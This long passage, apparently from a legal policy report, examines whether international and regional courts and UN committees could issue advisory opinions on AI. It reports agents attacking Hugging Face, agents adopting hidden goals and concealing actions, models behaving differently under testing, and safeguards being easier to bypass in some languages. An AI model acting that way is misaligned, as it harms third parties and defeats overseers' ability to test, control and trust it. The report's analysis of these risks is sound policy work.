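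The Court also has stronger powers, which Michael Becker and Cecily Rose describe in Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Not-Quite “Phantom Experts”?* (2024). It can call witnesses and experts, who take an oath and answer the parties' questions, and it can appoint its own experts. In advisory proceedings, the judges decide how far to apply these rules.

International courts rarely appoint experts, even in lawsuits. Becker and Rose mention two recent examples, a maritime boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua and the compensation phase of the Congo's case against Uganda. In the much older *Corfu Channel* case, court-appointed naval experts visited the Albanian coast and reported that a normal lookout would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

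The biggest difference between advisory proceedings and a trial is that nobody has to prove anything. In a lawsuit, a state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, and loses the point if it cannot. In advisory proceedings, the Court asks only whether it has enough information to reach a judicial conclusion on the disputed facts that matter, a test it set out in its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, the Court decided that it had enough. Israel had argued only about whether the Court should answer, but UN reports supplied the missing information.

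### The missing facts of 1996

In paragraph 15 of its nuclear weapons opinion, the Court expected to answer the question without "scenarios" or contested technical information, but by paragraph 94 it needed some of that information.

The judges lacked the facts to assess the argument that a "clean" attack with a small, low-yield weapon could be lawful. They said that no government defending this view had specified the precise circumstances that would justify such an attack, or shown whether limited use would tend to escalate into all-out use of much larger weapons. The same lack of facts kept them from accepting the opposing view in paragraph 95, that every use would be unlawful, and in paragraph 97 they gave it as one of their reasons for leaving the self-defence question open.

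Paragraph 94 reads like a complaint that the nuclear powers had failed to prove their case. But because the Court had already set aside the dispute over the burden of proof, it responded to the gap in the evidence by leaving the question open rather than ruling against them. The governments that knew most about the weapons therefore had little reason to tell the judges more.

Experts could have supplied some of the missing facts, such as an estimate of how many civilians would die if a low-yield weapon hit warships far from land. But no one could have told the Court reliably whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited, because there has never been one and the answer requires predicting how political leaders would behave under extreme pressure.

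The Court could instead have given a conditional answer, for example that a low-yield attack is unlawful unless the attacker can confine its effects to military targets. It could have said this without predicting escalation. The weakness of a conditional answer is that each government then decides whether its own weapon meets the condition.

### Science that governments had approved

The climate judges could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose process the ICJ described in paragraph 60 of its opinion. The IPCC has 195 member countries, and every five to seven years its experts review thousands of scientific papers. They present each finding either as a fact or with a stated level of confidence. Other experts and governments review the drafts, and government representatives go through each summary for policymakers line by line.

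A government that disputed these summaries in The Hague would therefore have been disputing a text its own representatives had reviewed. The Court said in paragraph 74 that it would rely primarily on the IPCC's reports, which participants agreed were the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. The General Assembly's request had also cited the scientific consensus. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) had relied on the same reports in 2024, after noting that none of the participants challenged their authority.

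With that settled, the ICJ could establish its facts in a few pages. It repeated the IPCC's findings that human activities have unequivocally caused global warming, and that the planet's surface was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century. It also noted that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change. Where the IPCC expressed only "high confidence" in a finding, the Court often reported that too. It also took its definition of the climate system from the IPCC, after checking that it was substantially the same as the one in the 1992 climate convention.

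Timing also helped. The IPCC finished its sixth round of reports in March 2023, the same month the General Assembly sent its question, and those reports were still the latest when the Court answered in 2025.

However, both courts used the science to establish fairly general facts. The ICJ did not have to work out how much damage any one country had caused, which would have been far more controversial. ITLOS also held that science alone does not determine which measures are necessary under the law of the sea. The agreed research made the judges' work easier, but they still had to decide what governments were obliged to do.

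### The private meeting with climate scientists

On 26 November 2024, six days before the climate hearings began, the judges met a group of past and present IPCC authors at the Peace Palace. The International Court of Justice's *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024), a short press release, gives the purpose as improving the Court's understanding of the IPCC's key findings. It names nine scientists, led by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea. The Court later recorded the meeting in paragraph 33 of its opinion, but it did not disclose in either document what anyone said.

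Becker and Rose welcome the judges' interest in the science but object that the meeting was held in private. States and organisations in the case could not question the scientists or respond to what they said, and there was no sign of a transcript. It was also unclear which rule the Court was using. Becker and Rose compare the meeting with the Court's occasional past use of "phantom experts", whom it consulted without telling the parties. Two judges had criticised that practice in a dissent in the 2010 pulp mill case. This time the Court announced the meeting and named the experts, but Becker and Rose call this only "a veneer of transparency".

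They accept that cross-examination by dozens of delegations would have been impractical. But the judges could have questioned the scientists in public, given the participants a transcript before the hearings, or sent written questions and put the answers in the case file. The European Court of Human Rights also sometimes hears experts in private, but the parties' representatives typically attend and the court keeps a verbatim record.

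Nicholas Robinson, a law professor at Pace University, defended the Court in a comment on the post in August 2025. He pointed out that the IPCC's reports are public, that other scientists review them extensively, and that states discuss them before publication. All the participants had access to the reports, many cited them, and, he wrote, none objected to the meeting. He thought the judges deserved praise for making the effort to understand the subject.

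Robinson's argument justifies relying on the reports, but not on what the scientists said about them. One of the nine was Friederike Otto, who studies how far climate change contributes to particular extreme weather events. If a judge asked how confidently scientists can link one flood to emissions, the answer could have influenced the Court's view of causation, and no government would have had a chance to reply. The damage was probably small, because the Court cited the published reports for its scientific findings. The Court could have avoided the problem by releasing a transcript.

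A similar meeting about AI would be much harder to defend. The IPCC scientists explained conclusions that governments had already reviewed, but AI researchers would give the judges their own views on a disputed subject. The choice of whom to invite could therefore determine what the judges took to be the facts.

### The UN's AI panel

The nearest equivalent to the IPCC is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members come from every region, with two each from the United States and China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

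The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. Its mandate is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also found growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions. A court could cite these findings, and the General Assembly could put the report in the dossier or refer to it in the request, as it did with the IPCC's work.

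However, the findings would not have the standing of the IPCC's. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content, so no government approved the text. The members affirm only broad agreement with it and need not endorse every point. The United States voted against appointing them. A government could tell the judges that it had never accepted a finding it disliked.

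One advantage of this independence is that governments cannot weaken a sentence before publication. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that such bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. A court also needs both, because it has to get the facts right and persuade governments to accept them.

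Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. This could matter in court, since the law gives duties to states and people, not software. But the panel's report also identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of some harms, so a judge who read all of it would be unlikely to conclude that nobody was responsible.

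### A second report, with many of the same authors

The other obvious source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments did not approve this text line by line either.

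If both reports reach the same conclusion, a court should be careful about treating their agreement as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, also worked on both. The UN panel cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the lack of independent testing. Together, the reports are better evidence that a large group of specialists holds a view than that two groups reached it separately.

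Specialists also disagree about the most extreme risks, as the 2022 survey cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* showed. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A judge could not derive a probability of harm from the lack of a guarantee.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was similarly careful about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In September, it announced a short assessment of the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that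 people will stay in control.

It offered two explanations. The more immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A careful government might only need to enforce ordinary security rules if the first explanation is enough, but it might have to restrict how companies train their models if the second is right. A court would have to choose between the two explanations or word its opinion to avoid choosing.

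### Evidence in private hands, and results that go out of date

Much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers mostly design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The ICJ cannot make a company hand over its records. It could ask the United States or China for them, but either government might refuse or not have them.

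The tests are also unreliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tests of a single agent can miss what happens when many agents work together. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* from UNIN, a UN innovation network, reports the panel's finding that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. A court could therefore learn little from a good result in English about the danger to people who use the model in another language.

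Even a sound technical finding may go out of date. The panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be very hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. It also cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate continued for as long as the climate proceedings lasted, the length would double at least four times between the request and the opinion, and systems would be completing tasks at least 16 times as long as those in the original dossier.

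The UN panel can respond faster than the IPCC. It published an advance unedited version of its assessment of the Hugging Face attack about two months afterward. But speed leaves less time for review, so a court would have to choose between recent evidence that few people had checked and better evidence about older systems.

### Which AI questions need the fewest facts

These difficulties would affect some requests much more than others.

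| Question for the court | Main facts it would need | How hard they are to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Does humanitarian law require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon? | What the weapon does without a person | Fairly easy |
| Do human rights treaties forbid governments to use social scoring? | How scoring affects people's access to jobs, services and courts | Fairly easy |
| Must states make AI companies report serious incidents? | Whether such incidents happen and cross borders | Fairly easy |
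| Can a particular autonomous weapon reliably distinguish civilians from fighters? | Its error rate in realistic conditions | Hard, because armed forces hold the data |
| Must states stop the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon? | How much help the models give | Hard, because the extent of the risk is unclear |
| Must states ban research on self-replicating AI? | How likely an escape is, and whether safeguards would work | Very hard |

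The first three questions are mainly about what a rule means. A judge does not need to know a drone's error rate to decide whether the law reserves certain decisions for people. The answer would also still be useful after the technology improved, unlike a finding that today's drones are too inaccurate.

International law has the most to offer on weapons, but the General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, and the panel left autonomous weapons out of its report. If the answer to a request depended on how well these weapons perform, the Court would have to rely on the governments that own them for that information. Those governments could do what the nuclear powers did in 1996 and claim that some uses are lawful without specifying which ones.

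Civilian AI, by contrast, has a growing body of shared research but much less settled law. If a court found a suitable duty of care, it could begin with a modest factual finding. Under the climate opinion, states must take account of plausible signs of danger, and the Hugging Face attack is a good example. Without knowing the probability of catastrophe, a court could say that governments must supervise companies whose agents break into other people's computers, but it would need to know much more to say that only a complete ban was enough.

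The Court could also say what states must do to obtain the missing evidence. If states must look for the information they need, as the climate judges held, a government with AI developers on its territory might have to require access to their test results and incident records. The Court could say this without seeing the records itself, and its answer would not go out of date when the companies released new models.

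## Advisory opinions of the regional human rights courts

In the Americas, a single government can ask a regional court for an advisory opinion, and in Africa an association of lawyers has done so. By contrast, states that want the UN General Assembly to send a question to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) need a majority vote. The regional courts interpret human rights treaties, so they would have law to apply to questions about AI.

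| Court | Who may ask | About what | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, San José | Any member of the Organization of American States (OAS); OAS bodies within their fields | The American Convention on Human Rights and other human rights treaties that apply in the Americas; a state's own laws | Not binding as a judgment, but the Court says national authorities must take it into account |
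| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | Mainly the highest courts of states that have joined Protocol 16 | Questions of principle about rights under the European Convention, arising in a pending case | Not binding |
| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, Arusha | African Union (AU) members and bodies; African organisations that the AU recognises | Any legal matter relating to the African Charter or other relevant human rights instruments | Not binding |

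### One government is enough in the Americas

Article 64 of the American Convention allows any OAS member, even one that has not joined the convention, to consult the Inter-American Court about the convention and "other treaties concerning the protection of human rights in the American states". In 1982 the Court read those words to include any human rights provision in a treaty that applies in the region, even if the treaty is mainly about something else.

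A request from Mexico in the 1990s shows how far this reading goes. US states had sentenced Mexican citizens to death without telling them that they could contact their consulate, so Mexico asked the Court about the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The United States, which had joined that treaty but not the American Convention, objected that Mexico was presenting a dispute as a general question. The Court answered anyway in 1999, and found that a state violates the right to life if it executes a foreigner after failing to give them this information.

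Recent questions have been just as broad. Argentina asked about care as a human right, and Guatemala's 2024 request concerns the legal status of democracy, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Question of Democracy Before the Inter-American Court* (2026).

The Court can decline a request, and has been more specific than the ICJ about when it would. Mexico's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2022), which concerns gun companies, lists the grounds. A question should not conceal a lawsuit, seek an early ruling on a matter that could come to the Court as a case, or draw the judges into a legal or political dispute inside one country. Nor should it ask them to settle facts or repeat what they have already decided. In 2018 the Court turned down a question about the impeachment of presidents.

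Almost anyone may send written views to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. For its climate opinion, the court received 263 briefs from 613 contributors, including states, universities, individuals and one company. An AI developer or a safety campaign could therefore submit its views without first finding a sympathetic government.

The Court also claims more authority for its advisory opinions than the ICJ does for its own. In 2006 it told national judges to check their countries' laws against the American Convention as the Court interprets it, a doctrine known as conventionality control. In 2014, in an opinion on migrant children, it extended the doctrine to its advisory opinions. A judge in Peru, for instance, would have to consider an opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026), a tracker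 of rulings that refer to the recent climate opinions, includes a special note on the doctrine.

The treaty basis for this claim is weak. The convention obliges states to comply with judgments in cases to which they are parties, but it does not mention conventionality control. The doctrine works where national judges accept it, as many in Latin America do to varying degrees. It does not apply to countries that are not parties to the convention, such as the United States and Canada.

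### Harm across a border

In 2016 Colombia asked the Court about large construction projects that could damage the Caribbean Sea and the people who live beside it. Its question was limited to waters covered by a regional environmental treaty. The judges dropped that limit and wrote about environmental harm in general. They adopted the opinion, known as OC-23/17, in November 2017. (OC stands for *opinión consultiva*.)

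They had to decide whether a state owes human rights duties to people in another country. Under the American Convention, a state must protect everyone subject to its "jurisdiction", which usually means everyone on its territory. The Court held that people abroad also come under a state's jurisdiction if two conditions are met:

1. The harmful activity takes place on the state's territory or under its control, so that the state is in a position to prevent the damage.
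2. There is a causal link between that activity and the violation of the people's rights.

The Court then said that, to prevent significant environmental damage, states must regulate and supervise dangerous activities, require impact assessments, prepare emergency plans and warn countries that might be harmed. The ICJ set out a similar list in 2025 as duties that states owe to one another, whereas under OC-23/17 states also owe them to the individuals whose lives or health are at risk.

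The European Court has rejected this approach to jurisdiction. Six young people from Portugal complained that Portugal and 32 other countries were doing too little about climate change. In April 2024 the court held that the other 32 countries did not have jurisdiction over the applicants merely because those countries' emissions affected Portugal. The judges feared that such a test would expand states' duties almost without limit.

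The disagreement matters when AI systems do harm abroad. Suppose an agent in a Chilean data centre disables hospital computers in Argentina and patients die. Under the reasoning of OC-23/17, their families could argue that the patients were under Chile's jurisdiction, since Chile could regulate the data centre. Under the European reasoning, that argument would probably fail. OC-23/17 concerns environmental damage, so the Inter-American Court would have to decide whether the same test covers software. The test fits software fairly well, because it depends on who could have prevented the harm. But the European concern also applies, since almost any online service can affect people everywhere.

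### The climate emergency opinion

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The Court held hearings in Barbados, Brasília and Manaus, and released its advisory opinion, OC-32/25, on 3 July 2025, nearly 30 months after the request. It reformulated the two governments' questions, according to Mondaq's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Takes a Landmark Step*.

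The opinion is far longer than the ICJ's, with 234 pages and more than 1,000 footnotes according to CEJIL's *From Climate Science to Climate Justice*. The Court recognised a right to a healthy climate, derived from the right to a healthy environment. It called for enhanced due diligence and expected states to regulate companies in some detail, for example by making them disclose their emissions.

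The seven judges split four to three on two findings. The majority recognised nature as a holder of rights. It also held that a peremptory norm, one that no treaty may set aside, prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends.

Hernandez López, the Court's president at the time, praised the opinion as a whole but dissented on both points in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López* (2025). Her objection to nature's rights starts from Article 1(2) of the convention, which defines a person as a human being. In 2016 the Court had held that organisations have no rights of their own under the convention, except for indigenous and tribal peoples and trade unions. Both exceptions rested on existing legal texts and protected actual people. A river cannot file a complaint, suffer a personal injury or receive compensation, so she thought states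 would have to amend the convention or write a new treaty to give nature rights. She added that judges can already protect rivers and forests through the human right to a healthy environment.

The majority replied that lawyers should move beyond the inherited idea of nature as property, and that recognising nature's rights fits states' duty to adopt protective laws. These arguments may give a legislature good reason to act, but the dissent interprets this treaty more convincingly.

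The finding about irreversible damage is the closest any international court has come to declaring a new red line in an advisory opinion. A state that breaches a peremptory norm cannot excuse itself by showing that it took enough care, as it could under a due diligence obligation. The finding is also the hardest to defend. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, and four judges of a regional court cannot supply that acceptance. The ICJ made no such finding in its own climate opinion three weeks later. The regional court's majority also did not list the activities that would cross the line, so a government that licensed a mine or an oil field could argue that the project fell short of irreversible harm.

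Hernandez López partly dissented on three further points, including the legal nature of the right to a healthy climate and the treatment of evidence and causation. Her general objection is that judges may not interpret a treaty beyond what states consented to. This objection would apply equally to a new peremptory norm against self-replicating AI.

### Mexico's question about gun companies

The advisory request that Mexico filed on 11 November 2022 is the closest any has come so far to a question about technology producers. Mexico estimated that smugglers bring more than 500,000 guns a year into the country from the United States. It was already suing American manufacturers in American courts, alleging that they sold guns in ways they knew would supply criminals.

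Mexico asked the Court seven questions. They included whether careless or deliberate marketing of guns can undermine the rights to life and humane treatment, whether the companies bear international responsibility for such marketing, and what states must do about these companies. In the sixth question, Mexico asked whether a state may give the arms industry immunity from victims' claims. Mexico worded this question for states in general, but an American law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, grants nearly that immunity.

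The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Informe Anual 2023* records 64 written observations and two days of hearings that November. Just Security's *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that 62 of them supported Mexico's position. Only the United States and the NSSF, the American gun industry's trade association, opposed it.

Mexico lost its main lawsuit while the judges deliberated. In 2025, the US Supreme Court held that the immunity law protected the manufacturers (ICIJ, *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking*, 2026). Mexico's second suit, against five gun shops in Arizona, continued.

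The Inter-American Court adopted its opinion, OC-30/25, on 3 December 2025 and released it on 5 March 2026 (Neff, 2026, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking*). The answer had taken almost 40 months. The Court found that states must exercise due diligence over activities that may lead to gun trafficking. They must mark and trace weapons, assess the risks of imports and exports, supervise manufacturers and dealers, and cooperate with one another. They must also ensure that companies take measures to avoid or reduce the risk that their activities violate human rights (para. 91). Victims must have effective remedies in court, including for harm across borders (para. 102).

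A *Just Security* article by the legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry calls the opinion a real advance on the duties of private companies. One would expect someone in that post to read it favourably. The Court did write that companies must take preventive steps of their own, but it has no jurisdiction over them and can enforce only the state's duties.

*The Court That Built the Advisory Opinion It Refused to Complete*, a post on EJIL: Talk!'s *Organization of American States* page, calls the result a setback for Mexico because the Court never directly answered the question about immunity. The right to an effective remedy seems to rule out such immunity, since a victim whose claim is barred from the start has no remedy. Jonathan Lowy, an American lawyer who represented Mexico in its lawsuit, drew that conclusion and told ICIJ that the American immunity law is contrary to human rights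 law. But he had to infer this from the opinion, so a lawyer for the industry can reply that the Court was asked about immunity and did not find it unlawful.

Another gap concerns the country that exports the guns. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Inter‑American Court’s Warning Shot* describes a concurring opinion by Judge Ricardo Pérez Manrique, who thought the Court had said too little about a state's responsibility when it fails to regulate its arms industry and the weapons harm people abroad. OC-23/17 offered a test for this kind of harm. But the United States has never ratified the American Convention, so nobody can sue it before the Court, regardless of which test applies.

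The questions in a request about AI could closely follow Mexico's: what must states do about a company that releases a model knowing that criminals will use it, and may states shield developers from victims' claims? The reasoning of OC-30/25 on supervision and remedies would apply easily to AI, because the Court based it on the rights to life, personal integrity and access to justice.

The detailed duties would not transfer to AI so easily. States must mark and trace guns because several firearms treaties require it, and no equivalent treaty exists for AI models. Mexico's complaint also exposed a weakness in due diligence. Asking a company to look for risks helps if it has overlooked them, but Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew where their guns were going and sold them anyway. For a developer in that position, the important question is immunity, and the sponsors of an AI request should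 ask it separately and near the top.

### Europe: questions from judges

Governments cannot send the European Court of Human Rights a general question about AI. Under the court's oldest advisory procedure, only the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments of the Council of Europe, can request an opinion. The committee may not ask about the content or scope of the rights in the European Convention, so its few requests have concerned matters such as how states nominate judges to the court.

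Protocol 16, in force since August 2018, opened a more useful route. The highest courts of a state that has joined the protocol may ask how to interpret or apply those rights when they need the answer for a case before them. A panel of five judges decides whether to accept the request, and the Grand Chamber of 17 judges answers it. The national court then decides its own case and does not have to follow the opinion. France's Court of Cassation made the first request, asking whether French law had to recognise the intended mother of a child born through surrogacy in California. It received an answer within six months.

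A supreme court could use the same procedure for AI, for example when hearing a challenge to police facial recognition. The opinion would come before the European Court had found any violation in that case, but the national courts would already have a dispute before them, with parties and evidence. More than 20 states have joined Protocol 16, though Britain and Germany have not.

The European Court can also give advisory opinions on a technology treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which governs the use of biology and medicine, including genetic testing and research on embryos. Under Article 29, a government that has joined the convention, or the Council of Europe's bioethics committee, can ask the Court to interpret it without a pending case.

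Nobody used Article 29 until December 2019, when the committee asked about people with serious mental disorders. Article 7 of the convention allows doctors to treat them without consent in some circumstances, subject to "protective conditions prescribed by law". The committee asked which conditions a state had to provide as a minimum, and whether the same conditions apply when the treatment is meant to protect other people.

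In September 2021 the Court refused to answer, accepting that Article 29 gives it an advisory role but holding that these questions fell outside its competence for two reasons. First, the drafters of Article 7 had deliberately left the choice of conditions to each state, so the Court could not make them more specific by interpretation. Second, the safeguards overlapped with rights under the European Convention, such as the right to liberty, and the Court would not define those rights in response to an abstract question that the Committee of Ministers would not have been allowed to ask.

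The refusal matters for anyone drafting an AI treaty because negotiators often agree on a vague phrase, such as "appropriate safeguards", and expect judges to define it later. The Oviedo decision shows that judges may treat the vagueness as a choice they must respect. An AI treaty would also overlap heavily with existing human rights, because surveillance and discrimination are the harms it would most likely cover. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids the problem by having no advisory clause. A future treaty with a clause like Article 29 would need duties precise enough to interpret, and a court that is allowed to discuss human rights when interpreting them.

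### Africa: a request from lawyers

Article 4 of the protocol that created the African Court lets AU members, the AU, its organs and "any African organization recognized by" the AU request advisory opinions. In 2017 the Court rejected a request from SERAP, a Nigerian campaign group, because it had observer status only with the African human rights commission. The Court held that the AU itself must recognize an organization, through observer status or a cooperation agreement.

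The Pan African Lawyers Union (PALU) has such an agreement. In 2020 it obtained an opinion that vagrancy laws, many of them colonial, violate the African Charter. On 2 May 2025 it filed a request on climate change with the support of four civil society groups, according to Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the human rights obligations*. The request, which needed no government sponsor, concerns the African Charter and other regional treaties, including those on women's rights and on people displaced within their own countries.

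The African Court accepted written observations until 30 March 2026, according to CGLJ's *How to Submit Written Observations on the African Court’s Advisory Opinion* (2026). The opinion was still pending in early July, when Verfassungsblog's *Anticipating a Climate Moment in Arusha* (2026) called it the most anticipated in the Court's history.

A recognised group could ask about AI in the same way. But Article 4 bars questions related to a matter that the African human rights commission is examining. A pending complaint about a government's facial recognition system, for example, could block part of a request. A government may also feel less bound by an opinion if it didn't want the question asked.

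### What a regional request on AI could settle

There is no public sign that any state or regional body plans to request an opinion on AI. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an OAS body that examines complaints and can itself request opinions from the Court, held a regional hearing on AI in early 2025. *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, by TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group that contributed to the hearing, describes a discussion of both the risks of AI and the measures needed to develop it responsibly. Such a hearing can lead to a request, but often does not. Mexico requested an opinion on gun companies in November 2022, the month after its hearing on them.

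The Inter-American Court of Human Rights would be the best place to request an opinion. The sponsor would not need other states' votes, and the Court has been willing to develop the law. At the pace of the Court's climate and firearms opinions, a request filed in December 2026 would get an answer between mid-2029 and the spring of 2030.

The Court would have the most law to work with on surveillance. The American Convention protects privacy, expression and assembly. The Court also recognised a right to control one's personal data in a 2023 judgment about Colombian intelligence agencies that spied on a group of human rights lawyers. It could say whether police may scan every face in a public square, or whether they need a court order and a specific suspect. National judges have begun to face such questions. In 2022, a judge in Buenos Aires ruled against the city's live facial recognition system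 because the authorities had introduced it without proper safeguards.

On discrimination, the judges could decide what a government must check before it lets software rank people for welfare payments or parole, and whether a person is entitled to an explanation. On company duties, they could extend OC-30/25 by saying how states must supervise companies and what remedies states owe people harmed by AI products. These answers would cover several proposed red lines on how people use AI, including mass surveillance and social scoring.

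The proposed bans on what AI systems can do would be a much bigger step. The Court could reason from the right to life that states must prevent the release of systems that nobody can shut down. The majority that found a peremptory norm against irreversible environmental damage might even have declared an absolute prohibition on releasing them. But that majority had a margin of only one vote, and the judges serve six-year terms, so several may have left before the Court could answer.

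Such an opinion would also have little effect in the countries where companies build the most capable models. China is not a member of the OAS. The United States is, and the Court could interpret a treaty that the United States has joined, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as Mexico asked it to do in 2022. But the United States does not accept the Court's authority and has long maintained that the covenant does not apply outside US territory.

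However, American and Chinese companies sell their products in Latin America, and the states there would have to regulate what happens on their own territory. If the Court held that police may not use live facial recognition without a warrant, Brazil or Chile would have to stop its police from doing so, regardless of who made the software. A supplier would then have to change the product or lose the customer. This pressure applies only to systems that companies want to sell to Latin American governments, so it would not affect a model that a laboratory in California is still training.

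## General comments of the UN human rights committees

The committees that monitor the UN's human rights treaties can interpret those treaties without being asked. They publish their interpretations as general comments, which some committees call general recommendations. Four of these texts already take positions on autonomous weapons, police algorithms, the profiling of children or the risks of new technology.

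### How a committee writes one

Each of the main UN human rights treaties has its own committee of independent experts, who do not represent their governments. The committee on racial discrimination, for example, has 18 members and monitors a convention with 182 parties, according to Moeckli's *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)*. A treaty's parties usually elect its committee, but the UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

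The Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Human Rights Council, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 40(4) of the covenant lets it send the parties "such general comments as it may consider appropriate". OHCHR's *Call for input* (2025), from the UN human rights office, cites that article as the basis for a new comment on freedom of association, General Comment 38. The committee has taken these steps so far, as International Law Observer and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre (2026) describe them:

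1. It published a concept note and made one member, Hélène Tigroudja, responsible for the draft.
2. It invited unions, universities, campaigners and others to send information by 19 December 2025.
3. Its members finished a first reading of the draft in March 2026.
4. It took comments on that draft from governments and the public until 30 June 2026.

The members then go through the text again, slowly, before they adopt it. A United Nations (2016) meeting record shows the committee debating paragraph 14 of its draft on the right to life. A United Nations (2018) record shows that the second reading was under way by the spring of 2018, when members returned to a paragraph they had put aside. In October they were still amending a passage that mentioned climate change, according to another United Nations (2018) record. They adopted the text at the end of the month, more than three years after the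 public discussion that began the work.

### Weapons and the right to life

General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, is the Human Rights Committee's third comment on the right to life, which is protected by Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It has 70 paragraphs. The first comment, from 1982, filled a page and a half, according to an article from LCNP, an American lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons.

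In paragraph 65 of General Comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee says that states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons, including new ones, "must always consider their impact on the right to life". It gives the example of autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which it concludes "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, until someone has shown that using them would comply with the right to life and other relevant law.

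This is a condition, not a ban. It helps opponents of the weapons because a government would have to establish that a weapon is lawful before using it. But the committee did not say who decides whether a weapon is lawful, so a defence ministry could rely on its own review. The committee says states "must" consider the right to life, but uses "should" for everything else. A government could even argue that "developed *and* put into operation" allows it to develop a weapon as long as it does not deploy it.

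In paragraph 64, the committee said that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify military targets. An army that uses AI to recommend targets would therefore have to explain something about how the system chooses them.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons also threaten other rights, including privacy, because developing AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance. That is plausible for a drone trained to recognise people, but much less so for one like the Harpy, which looks for radar installations.

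The committee was blunter about weapons of mass destruction, writing in paragraph 66 that using them, or threatening to, "is incompatible with respect for the right to life". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had not gone that far in 1996. The committee also said that states must take steps such as destroying their stockpiles, but "in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear power can read those words as limiting its duties to those in treaties it has already joined.

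The committee had tried something similar in a 1984 comment, which called on states to prohibit nuclear weapons and recognise their use as a crime against humanity. Twelve years later, the ICJ still found no general ban, and the governments that own nuclear weapons had not accepted one.

### Profiling children and profiling suspects

The clearest prohibition in the four texts concerns advertising. Paragraph 42 of the Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights* (2021), which covers the digital environment, calls on states to "prohibit by law the profiling or targeting of children of any age" for commercial purposes, based on digital records of their characteristics. The committee also wanted to stop companies from using emotional analytics, software that infers what people feel, to promote products to children. It made no exception for companies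 that take precautions, so this part of the comment works much like a red line.

Other passages are less precise. Under paragraph 75, digital surveillance of children should not happen "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge". Under paragraph 62, states should ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, paragraph 62 would forbid a mathematics program from praising a child for a correct answer. A court would probably limit it to harmful manipulation, and would then have to decide what counts as manipulation.

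The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* deals with AI only in law enforcement. It explains how software can repeat the bias of the police who supplied its data. If officers have made too many arrests in one neighbourhood, a program trained on those arrests will predict more crime there, and the police will send more officers. Those officers will make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the prediction.

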